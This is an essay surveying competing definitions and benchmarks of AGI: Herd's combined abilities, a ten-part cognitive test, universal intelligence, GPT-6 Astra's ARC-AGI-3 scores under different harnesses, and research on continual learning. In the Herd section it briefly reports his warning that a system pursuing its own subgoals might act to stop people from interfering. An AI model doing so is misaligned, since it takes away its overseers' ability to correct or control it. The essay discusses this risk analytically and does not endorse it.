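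A system with a fixed core could still help build a better successor, much as human scientists have advanced AI without redesigning their brains. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that recursive improvement does not require one AI to rewrite itself.

### Do autonomy, reasoning and learning need each other?

Seth Herd, who has studied how the brain performs complex cognition for more than two decades, defines AGI in *Real AGI* as "Reasoning, Reflective Entities with Autonomy and Learning", where "reflective" means able to think about their own thinking. He argues that each of these abilities makes the others more useful, and he expects AI systems to combine them soon.

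The clerk who pays a building firm's suppliers, for example, might need 20 minutes to work out that an invoice covers two merged deliveries. If she remembers the explanation, each later one might take a minute, so the first hundred would take her 119 minutes instead of 2,000. She can also phone the supplier to ask when it merges deliveries, without waiting for her manager to suggest it. This autonomy helps because the answer gives her something new to reason about and remember.

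Thórisson makes a stronger claim, that general learning without a teacher is impossible without reasoning. A learner can observe only a small part of an unfamiliar situation, so it has to guess at the rest, and some guesses will conflict. To choose between them, it has to compare the arguments for each, which is a form of reasoning and requires it to inspect its own knowledge. Thórisson defines reasoning broadly, as any process that evaluates evidence and produces a testable output through logical argument, whether or not it resembles conscious thought. This breadth makes the claim easier to defend but less useful to engineers deciding what to build.

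Sheikhlar and colleagues offer some evidence for it. They trained a reinforcement-learning program to balance a pole on a moving cart, then reversed the direction of the forces it applied. Almost everything else stayed the same, but the program took about four times as long to relearn the task as it had to learn it. A system that could infer that left and right had been swapped might have adapted much sooner. Still, this was one program on one task, and reasoning doesn't always produce a skill, since a cyclist whose handlebars suddenly worked in reverse could understand the problem at once and still fall off.

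Other systems show that the abilities can exist separately. Language models with fixed weights have produced proofs of open mathematical conjectures, so difficult reasoning does not require a model to keep learning after training. A payroll program needs almost no reasoning or learning to run on its own. Wang accepts that reasoning or learning alone is often enough to solve a specific problem. The evidence is therefore stronger for Herd's claim that the abilities help each other than for the claim that they need each other. A system that has to cope with unfamiliar situations for years has the most to gain from combining them.

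Herd also thought that adding the missing abilities to language models would be relatively easy compared with developing the models. Several commenters on his essay disagreed. One argued that the connections between the parts of such a system would have to be learned, which would slow progress. Herd replied that he had worked on two large projects to join such parts and that both had been a nightmare, but that a language model's general intelligence makes it better at controlling the other parts. Language models have since become much better at reasoning and working autonomously, which supports him, but lasting learning has developed more slowly.

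If Herd is right, it will be hard to follow Anthony Aguirre's advice to build powerful tools that don't combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Companies have a reason to add each ability because it makes a product more useful. Herd also warns that a system pursuing its own subgoals might find it useful to stop people from interfering. One commenter noted that a team may promise to leave out a dangerous component while other teams are already building it.

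## A ten-part test modelled on human cognition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a pass mark for AGI, which Thórisson and his colleagues do not do for cumulative learning. The paper, whose 33 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, requires an AGI to at least match a well-educated adult, both in the range of mental tasks it can handle and in how well it does them. It turns this requirement into a test, partly about learning, with ten parts worth 10% each. A system that scores 100% is an AGI.

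### Where the ten parts come from

The ten parts follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. For more than a century, psychologists have given people mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people do well, a method called factor analysis. If people who solve drawn mazes quickly are also good at recognising rotated shapes, both tests probably draw on a common ability.

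*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes the theory's three levels. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a maze, are at the bottom. Above them are broad abilities, such as visual processing. General intelligence is at the top, because people who are strong in one broad ability tend to be strong in the others. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow the theory, although some psychologists criticize it.

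AI systems need not share these links between abilities. If a woman can solve hard calculus problems, we can safely guess that she will also remember tomorrow what she did today, but the same guess about a language model would be wrong. This is a good reason to test an AI on every ability separately, and also a reason to doubt that categories found by studying people are the natural ones for machines.

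### The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each ability is worth ten points:

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
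| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
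| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained, ten came from images and sound, seven from reasoning and six from mathematics.

Many of the tasks are easy for people. A tester might ask what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, show the system a film and ask about the plot, or have it work out a hidden rule for sorting cards when told only "right" or "wrong" after each attempt. The test specifies tasks rather than a fixed list of questions, and testers are meant to rephrase questions in case a company has trained its model on the answers. Two testers could therefore arrive at somewhat different totals.

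The pass mark is higher than the definition suggests. A score of 100% requires mastery of everything from calculus to the aims of the Congress of Vienna, and many well-educated adults would score lower.

Autonomy is not one of the ten abilities. Planning earns one point out of 100, the same as working out which letter is missing from "do_r". The definition also excludes economic value, because a product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. An AGI doesn't have to improve itself either. "A Definition of AGI" uses a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that could carry out all of AI research and create markedly better systems without people, and says it could arrive before or after AGI.

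No one appears to have published a full set of scores for a 2026 model. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guessed that GPT-5.4 would do better with a good harness, especially on memory, but would not reach 100%. The table records how two older models scored, and later models have improved a great deal, especially at reasoning and mathematics.

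### Why both models scored zero for storage

Four of the ten points for storage are for linking things, such as a voice and a name. Three are for remembering the gist of stories, films and past events, and three are for exact recall. A tester might introduce the system to several invented people, give it a 3,000-word story to read, teach it a cipher and tell it a phone number. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the system has to say which person is the botanist, explain the characters' motives, encrypt a message and repeat the number. Other tasks involve a longer wait. A user might mention that she now weighs 160 pounds, not 155, and ask for her body mass index a week later. The system should use the new weight without a reminder.

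Two rules make this very hard for a language model. The questions come in a new session, so the context no longer contains the earlier conversation, and external tools must be off. The model can then rely only on its weights, which have not changed since its release. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) gives this as the reason for the zeros. (Adam Khoja also co-wrote the definition.) Under these rules, any model with fixed weights would score close to zero, however capable it was in other ways.

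The result could change if testers read the second rule more loosely. The rule's only example of an external tool is internet search, so a tester could count a chatbot's saved notes as part of the system, and the chatbot might then repeat the phone number correctly. Whether a model has long-term memory depends partly on whether testers count its harness as part of the model.

Hendrycks and colleagues would probably object to counting the notes. They use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a strength hides a weakness, and long contexts are their main example. A programmer can put an entire codebase into the context, and the model then seems to know it. The clerk who pays a building firm's suppliers would be doing something similar if she remembered nothing overnight but reread every old invoice each morning. This might work in her first week, but after two years she would spend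 the whole day reading. Hendrycks and colleagues say that long contexts take a lot of computation to process, can overload the model's attention and do not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated information.

Document retrieval is another example. Software searches a collection of documents and copies relevant passages into the context, which makes the model less likely to invent facts. The authors think this conceals two weaknesses: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting memory of its own experience. If the clerk searched her files for "merged deliveries", she would find the invoices on which someone had written those words, but not a pattern that nobody had noticed. The authors would prefer a memory that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

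A system could get full marks for storage without learning cumulatively as Thórisson and colleagues define it. The tasks mostly test whether the system retains information, and it could pass many of them by storing each item separately. They do not test whether it combines what it learns into one body of knowledge, or whether earlier learning makes later learning easier.

### Why the total can mislead

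A model with no storage can score as much as 90% if it is perfect at everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a form of "amnesia" would severely limit such a system, so they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. Perfect storage would have raised GPT-5's score only from 57% to 67%. Its improvements over GPT-4 in reading, writing and mathematics also added 10 points.

An ordinary average has this problem because strengths make up for weaknesses. Fourati therefore uses a family of averages in which they do so less and less. For *n* scores, each written as *s*, the average with exponent *p* is:

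M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. With *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more than the geometric mean does. Suppose one system scores 90% on all ten abilities, while another scores 100% on nine and 0% on storage. Both have an ordinary average of 90%, but the geometric mean is 90% for the first system and 0% for the second.

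Fourati averages M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%. GPT-5's score falls to 24% from 58%, its total in an earlier version of the scores. Fourati supports this measure by noting that GPT-5 scored only about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. This is weak support because percentages on different tests do not share a scale.

The stricter averages also depend heavily on what replaces a zero. Fourati uses one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using 1% would give about 39%, although a memory that scores 1% is hardly more useful than one that scores zero. If the storage score rose to 30%, the geometric mean would rise to about 55%, while the ordinary average would rise by only three points. The stricter averages are therefore a good way to detect a missing ability, but a poor measure of the distance to AGI.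 The ten separate scores are more informative than either kind of average.

Khoja and Hiscott used the separate scores to forecast that ordinary engineering would close most of the gaps, including those in vision, hearing and speed, but that storage would need a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model that was perfect at everything else would still need more than half of the points for storage to score above 95%.

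### Universal intelligence, a definition without people

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without comparing machines to people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

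| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, which chooses each action on the basis of everything it has seen so far |
| μ | An environment, such as a game, that responds to actions with observations and rewards |
| E | All environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward is limited |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, here between 0 and 1 |
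| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter explain in an earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, that some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments. They give simpler environments more weight, in keeping with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

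Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of three and six bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/64. An agent that earned the full reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one would score 0.125. An agent that earned half the reward in the simple environment and all of it in the complex one would score 0.0625 + 0.0156, or about 0.078. The first agent scores higher, although many people would be more impressed by the second.

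Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it usually has to learn the rules as it goes. Learning therefore raises the score, but only through the rewards it brings. The formula has no separate term for memory and does not restrict how the agent works internally. An agent with fixed weights and a long enough context could score very well.

No one can calculate the score exactly, because no general method can find K(μ). Proving that a program is the shortest one that simulates an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and no method can tell in every case whether a program will eventually produce an answer or run forever. A researcher who finds a shorter program can lower the estimate of K(μ), but in general can't be sure that no still shorter one exists. The score can be approximated, and the AGI Society lists a related practical test, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's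 Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which uses automatically generated environments.

The formula would have problems even if someone could calculate it. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The score also depends on the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to measure a program's length. If an environment takes ten more bits to describe in another language, its weight falls by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter suggested adding a rule for choosing the machine, such as using the one with the fewest internal states, according to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

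The formula is more useful as a theoretical scale than as a test. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, place human-level AGI partway along a continuum of machine intelligence that ends in "Universal AI".

### Are people the right standard?

Critics have objected to several features of the ten-part test, starting with its equal weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose these to prioritise breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The choice has only a modest effect on the total. GPT-5 would score 51% if storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, and 63% if vision, hearing and speed were left out.

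A more serious problem is that the abilities overlap. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images. Poor vision can therefore lower a model's scores for reasoning and working memory as well as for visual processing, so vision counts for more than its official 10% weight.

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level" has no well-defined meaning, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare a machine with them. Ideas of intelligence also change. In IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, the psychologist Anna Ivanova says that people considered knowing many facts a hallmark of intelligence before encyclopedias and the internet made facts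 easy to look up.

The ten-part test avoids some of this vagueness by specifying tasks, often with a pass mark and a rule about tools. Majumdar himself holds that claims about AGI make sense only relative to stated tasks and resources. The choice of tasks still reflects a particular culture, and the authors acknowledge that their examples are specific to English.

Majumdar also proves that a small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. A system that succeeds at 91% of tasks passes a 90% threshold, but it could drop to 89% if testers replaced two tasks in every hundred. Any pass mark has this weakness, which is a reason not to put much weight on the exact moment when a system crosses the threshold.

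Another of his results is that no program can always determine correctly whether a system is an AGI, even if the program is the system itself. He concludes that self-improvement schemes that rely on such a check are ill-posed. But a system could improve itself without this check, by testing whether a new version does better at particular tasks.

Todd defends human ability as the standard for AGI because of what might happen once AI reaches it. An AI with narrower abilities than a person remains a tool that makes people more productive, whereas one that can do almost everything a person can would be more like an additional worker. This supports comparing AI with people, but not necessarily by testing ten mental abilities. Todd doubts that a score of 100% would be enough for AGI, because some important abilities are hard to test.

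In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that evolution specialised people for surviving in the physical world. Walking across a crowded room seems easy to us and chess seems hard, but for computers it has been the other way round. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, plays far worse than a good chess program. The paper argues that people think their intelligence is general only because they can't see their own blind spots.

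Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They think a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time or memory and in practice can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Both sides can be right because they use "general" differently. Carlsen's defeats show that human ability has limits, but he can also cook, drive and learn a language, which no chess program can do. Hendrycks and colleagues need only this more modest kind of generality, so the criticism applies more to the word than to the test.

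Goldfeder and colleagues also reject universal intelligence, because no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem. But Legg and Hutter's formula gives some environments far more weight than others, so one agent can score higher than another overall without excelling in every environment.

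Their proposed replacement is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This is closer to how Thórisson and colleagues think about AGI, and it avoids an endless checklist of skills. The earlier objections still apply, though. People are still part of the standard, and someone has to decide which tasks are useful, which the proposal doesn't settle.

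Learning speed is also different from cumulative learning. A system that mastered squash in an hour and forgot it overnight would score very well on a measure of learning speed if nobody tested it again. The storage test would detect the loss but would not measure how long the system took to learn.

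## GPT-6 Astra, the ARC-AGI-3 games and the announcement of an AGI era

The AI researcher François Chollet also judges intelligence by how a system learns. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines it as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills. By this definition, a chess program that needs millions of games to become a champion could be less intelligent than a child who learns to play decently in an afternoon. In September 2026, a benchmark based on Chollet's idea became central to the argument over whether AGI had been achieved.

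### Games without instructions

In 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs the benchmark. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of a rule that changes one coloured grid into another, then applies the rule to a new grid. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scores 98.5% on the first and 95.0% on the second. The ARC Prize Foundation writes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it believes developers' models had trained on many similar puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. One sign was that Google's Gemini 3 matched numbers to the right colours, although the prompt had not included this mapping.

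ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 games. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. They aren't told what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so players have to rely on basic ideas, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide. They must explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. This tests a kind of autonomy that GDPval leaves out, but only over short periods, since the median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

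Each game has several levels. The first is easy and shows the player how the game responds. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public in San Francisco. For most games, around ten people made one attempt each. ARC Prize kept only games that at least two people had finished. When it says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that each one can be solved by some people. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who tried one public game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

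The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people:

Level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is the median among people who completed that level. If the median is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%. One that takes 50 scores 4%, and ARC Prize stops it at that point. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a system that matches the human median on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. Systems get a little extra credit for beating the median on a level, but a game's total can't exceed 100%.

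Thinking does not count as an action, so the score measures how much experience a system needs with a game, not how much computation it uses.

### Astra's scores

The best model scored 0.5% when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and ARC Prize published its test results for the model the same day. It had used two harnesses and a set of 55 games that it keeps off the internet.

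The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary so that the model can continue. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each setting for how much the model reasons:

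| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

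The amount of reasoning greatly affected Astra's performance with the standard harness but hardly affected it with the adapter. With the standard harness, Astra did better with no extra reasoning than with a little, and ARC Prize does not explain why. More reasoning tended to lower the cost, presumably because Astra finished games in fewer turns. Its best run still cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

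OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra had used OpenAI's harness, as a footnote explained, while Sol had used the standard one. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase.

OpenAI's choice among its own runs matters much less, because all six adapter scores are above 96%. A draft it gave journalists before the launch listed 98.6%, which matches the adapter score at maximum effort, while the published post used the slightly higher score at high effort. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticised OpenAI for changing several published figures and called the practice of repeating tests until the numbers improve "benchmaxxing".

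More surprisingly, Astra at maximum effort with the adapter used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it eventually won. The median includes only people who completed the level, so it is a harder standard than the average tester's performance. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

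Astra's score may partly reflect practice on similar games before the test. Chollet's definition takes prior experience into account, but the score counts only actions inside the game. ARC Prize keeps the test games private, so a company can't simply train on them, but it can train on similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a warning sign in an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, which improved much less on a private set of puzzle games called Witness than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Astra also came out after the ARC-AGI-3 format was public. A similar test of Astra would help show how much of its skill extends to other kinds of games.

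### What the harness kept

OpenAI had already investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, was so bad at simple games. It found two causes in the official harness and described them in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published in July 2026.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol gradually lost the record of its moves as well.

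OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction. With the same weights, Sol then scored 38.3% on the 25 public games, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as much text.

The gap between Astra's two scores has a similar explanation. A model does better at a game when it can build on its earlier work, which is accumulation within the game. Some of the gap may instead come from training, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their past reasoning available, and removing it puts them in an unfamiliar situation. Preserved reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole gap. When ARC Prize set the reasoning effort to "none", there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Better handling of the rest of the conversation probably accounts for much of that increase.

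ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it wants to compare models under the same conditions, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games by deciding for itself what to write down. It also worries about harnesses that contain a human designer's strategies. In one test, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without it. OpenAI's two settings contain no advice about the games, and any developer can use them for other work, so they are a fair way to test what customers can buy. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

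Astra's notes help explain why it did so much better than Sol even in the standard harness. It invented a compact shorthand for each game. In one, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In another, it wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record its position, that it was carrying nothing, and its direction. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

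Astra went further when ARC Prize gave it a third harness, called PRO-LONG, in which it could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and check its predictions against what happened. Each program built on what Astra had already learned about the game. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize doesn't treat these runs as a comparison between Astra and people.

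### What carries over

Carrying everything learned on one level into the next can also do harm. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that won the first level of a game on the theory that the game contained pushable boxes, then failed the second level by relying on the same theory. A new level can change the objects, the layout and the way to win, so a player has to decide which of its beliefs are rules of the game and which were true only of the last level. This is a small example of what Thórisson and colleagues call defeasibility, in which better knowledge replaces worse.

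Under ARC Prize's published procedure, a model carries nothing over from one game to another. The testing policy lets a model keep its notes "throughout the environment", meaning for one game. The policy also requires agreements that AI companies will retain no data from the private tests, and ARC Prize does not update a model's weights between games. Astra therefore began its last game with the same knowledge as its first. The human testers attempted about nine games in a session, so they could at least pick up habits, such as trying every key at the start.

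The benchmark would not reveal much carry-over between games even if the rules allowed it, because ARC Prize designed the games to differ from one another. Its designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This prevents a system from winning by memory, but it also removes most of the benefit of having played before. The score is therefore strong evidence of fast learning within a game but almost no evidence about cumulative learning across games. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people who thought aloud while playing, calls for future benchmarks that require cumulative learning.

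*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested carry-over directly, using the older grid puzzles. The systems were given puzzles based on 25 rules, eight for each rule, with a new grid every time. A system received one penalty point for each wrong answer and each worked example it requested, and 16 points if it never found the answer. The researchers then gave it new grids for the same 25 rules, along with 100 puzzles whose rules it had never seen. They compared its penalty points with those of an identical system whose memory they wiped before every puzzle.

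Notes helped much less than one might expect. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, saved nothing measurable by keeping them. GLM-5.3 Flash saved about a quarter of its points on the familiar rules. It had written down every rule, but the harness displayed only six notes at a time and chose them without information about the next puzzle, so it displayed the rule GLM needed on only 40 of 154 occasions. When the researchers told GLM to write, check and store a program for each rule, the saving rose to 74%.

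None of these methods saved a measurable amount on unfamiliar rules, even though all the puzzles drew on the same basic operations. At best, the notes helped the systems reuse rules they had already worked out, not work out new ones. Training Qwen's weights, however, saved 29% on unfamiliar rules. Lenton and colleagues mostly used small models and the easiest of the ARC puzzles, and did not test Astra, whose notes might transfer better. Still, their results support Dwarkesh's doubt that notes can pass on a skill.

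### The claims that AGI had arrived

At Astra's launch news conference, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back and decide that AGI was created "about this time", possibly with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He went further in an interview, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition, so the only way to assess their claims is to use other people's definitions.

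The definition in OpenAI's charter would be the natural one for Brockman to use, but it is about outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test such work. Astra improved greatly at unfamiliar games but not at every kind of office work. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 41.4% and Sol 18.1% on AutomationBench, which tests business tasks that involve several applications. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than Sol on its version of GDPval.

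ARC Prize's own definition fits the games best, and Astra met the part of it that the games measure. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, which was consistent with what it said when it launched the benchmark, that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It argues that its definition covers any skill a human can acquire, whereas the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Learning to run a restaurant, for example, involves customers who change their minds, and the work has no defined end. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", which leaves open whether Astra would pass a broader test. ARC Prize is now considering how its next benchmarks could measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, neither of which ARC-AGI-3 tests.

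Joscha Bach also cares about efficient learning, but he counts the learning that happens before the test. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less. By ARC Prize's measure, Astra learns a game from about half as many actions as a person. Bach's measure also counts its training data, and Astra has read far more than anyone could in a lifetime. ARC Prize's measure is more useful to an employer who wants to know how fast a system will learn a new job, while Bach's is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether the learning method itself is as good as a brain's.

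Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the ten-part test modelled on human cognition, answered Huang with a list of ten very different tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. They would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. This standard requires breadth, so a high score on one family of games can satisfy little of it.

The AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests instead of choosing a single definition. It found evidence for several components of general intelligence, while others remained untested. It also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof and Astra had formalised and checked it, so only the formalisation and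 checking are evidence about Astra.

Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, replies that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point is a weak objection to the claim of human-level AGI, because a system that could do everything Goertzel can, only faster, would satisfy most of the definitions in use. The second is stronger, because people do invent things, but it needs a test of creativity. Astra has helped to prove new results about the gaps between prime numbers, so a critic would have to explain what kind of creativity is still missing.

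Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks the announcement came years late. In 2023 he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGI because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Predicting the next word well requires knowledge of almost everything people write about, so he suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. He says language and reasoning are not cleanly separate in language models, but accepts that people are different, since someone who loses language through brain damage may still be able to play chess or compose music.

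His definition depends only on breadth, which makes it consistent but not very informative about Astra. It puts Astra in the same category as the chatbots of 2023, although the difference between them matters far more than the category they share to anyone deciding what work to give an AI or how closely to supervise it.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, shows that such disagreements need not be about the facts. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several kinds of definition. Only definitions based on performance supported the claim. Those based on a human-style profile of abilities or on efficient learning did not, and economic definitions gave no clear answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He based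 the finding about efficient learning partly on ARC-AGI-2, where the best competition entry in 2025 scored 24%. Astra has since scored 95%, so that benchmark no longer supports the finding.

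## Attempts to make language models keep learning after training

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games in one harness and 99.9% in another that kept more of the model's earlier work, with the same weights in both. But nothing Astra learned in one game carried over to the next. Several research groups and companies are trying to make language models keep learning for years, as an employee does.

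### Five ways to carry something forward

Suppose a language model pays a building firm's suppliers, and in March it works out that one of them merges its deliveries at the end of each quarter. There are five main ways for this discovery to be of use in June:

| Method | What it keeps | Where | For how long | Does it merge old and new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context | The March invoices and the model's work on them, word for word | The text the model sees | Until the session ends or the space runs out | Only while the model works out an answer |
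| Written notes | Whatever the model wrote down | Files stored by the harness | Until someone deletes them | Only if the model rewrites its old notes |
| Retrieval | Whole documents or past conversations | A searchable database | Until someone deletes them | No, each item stays separate |
| Further training | Changes in what the model knows and does | The model's weights | Until later training overwrites them | Yes, but it can damage what was there |
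| Training a successor on earlier outputs | Whatever those outputs contain | The weights of a new model | As long as the new model is in use | Yes, along with the rest of the training data |

A long context preserves the most detail. However, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, point out that old and new experiences compete for the space. Models also tend to get worse as the context fills up. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, told Dwarkesh that this can happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than it later has to handle.

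Researchers at Georgia Tech developed Synapse, a method for teaching a language model new facts through further training. Another language model turns news into articles and questions, and the first model is trained on them. The researchers used invented news for the years 2030 to 2035, such as a Brazilian victory in the 2034 World Cup, so that no model could already know it. According to Inc. Russia, Synapse raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 to 79%, compared with 54% for one of the best alternative methods. It helped most with questions that involved connecting several events. But the trained models were sometimes worse at exact figures, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, and looking these up in a database still worked better.

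Training a successor lets knowledge accumulate across a series of models even if none of them learns while in use. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI companies already use older models to create or select training data for newer ones. Such training would help the building firm only if the AI company could see the firm's records and included the discovery in the training data.

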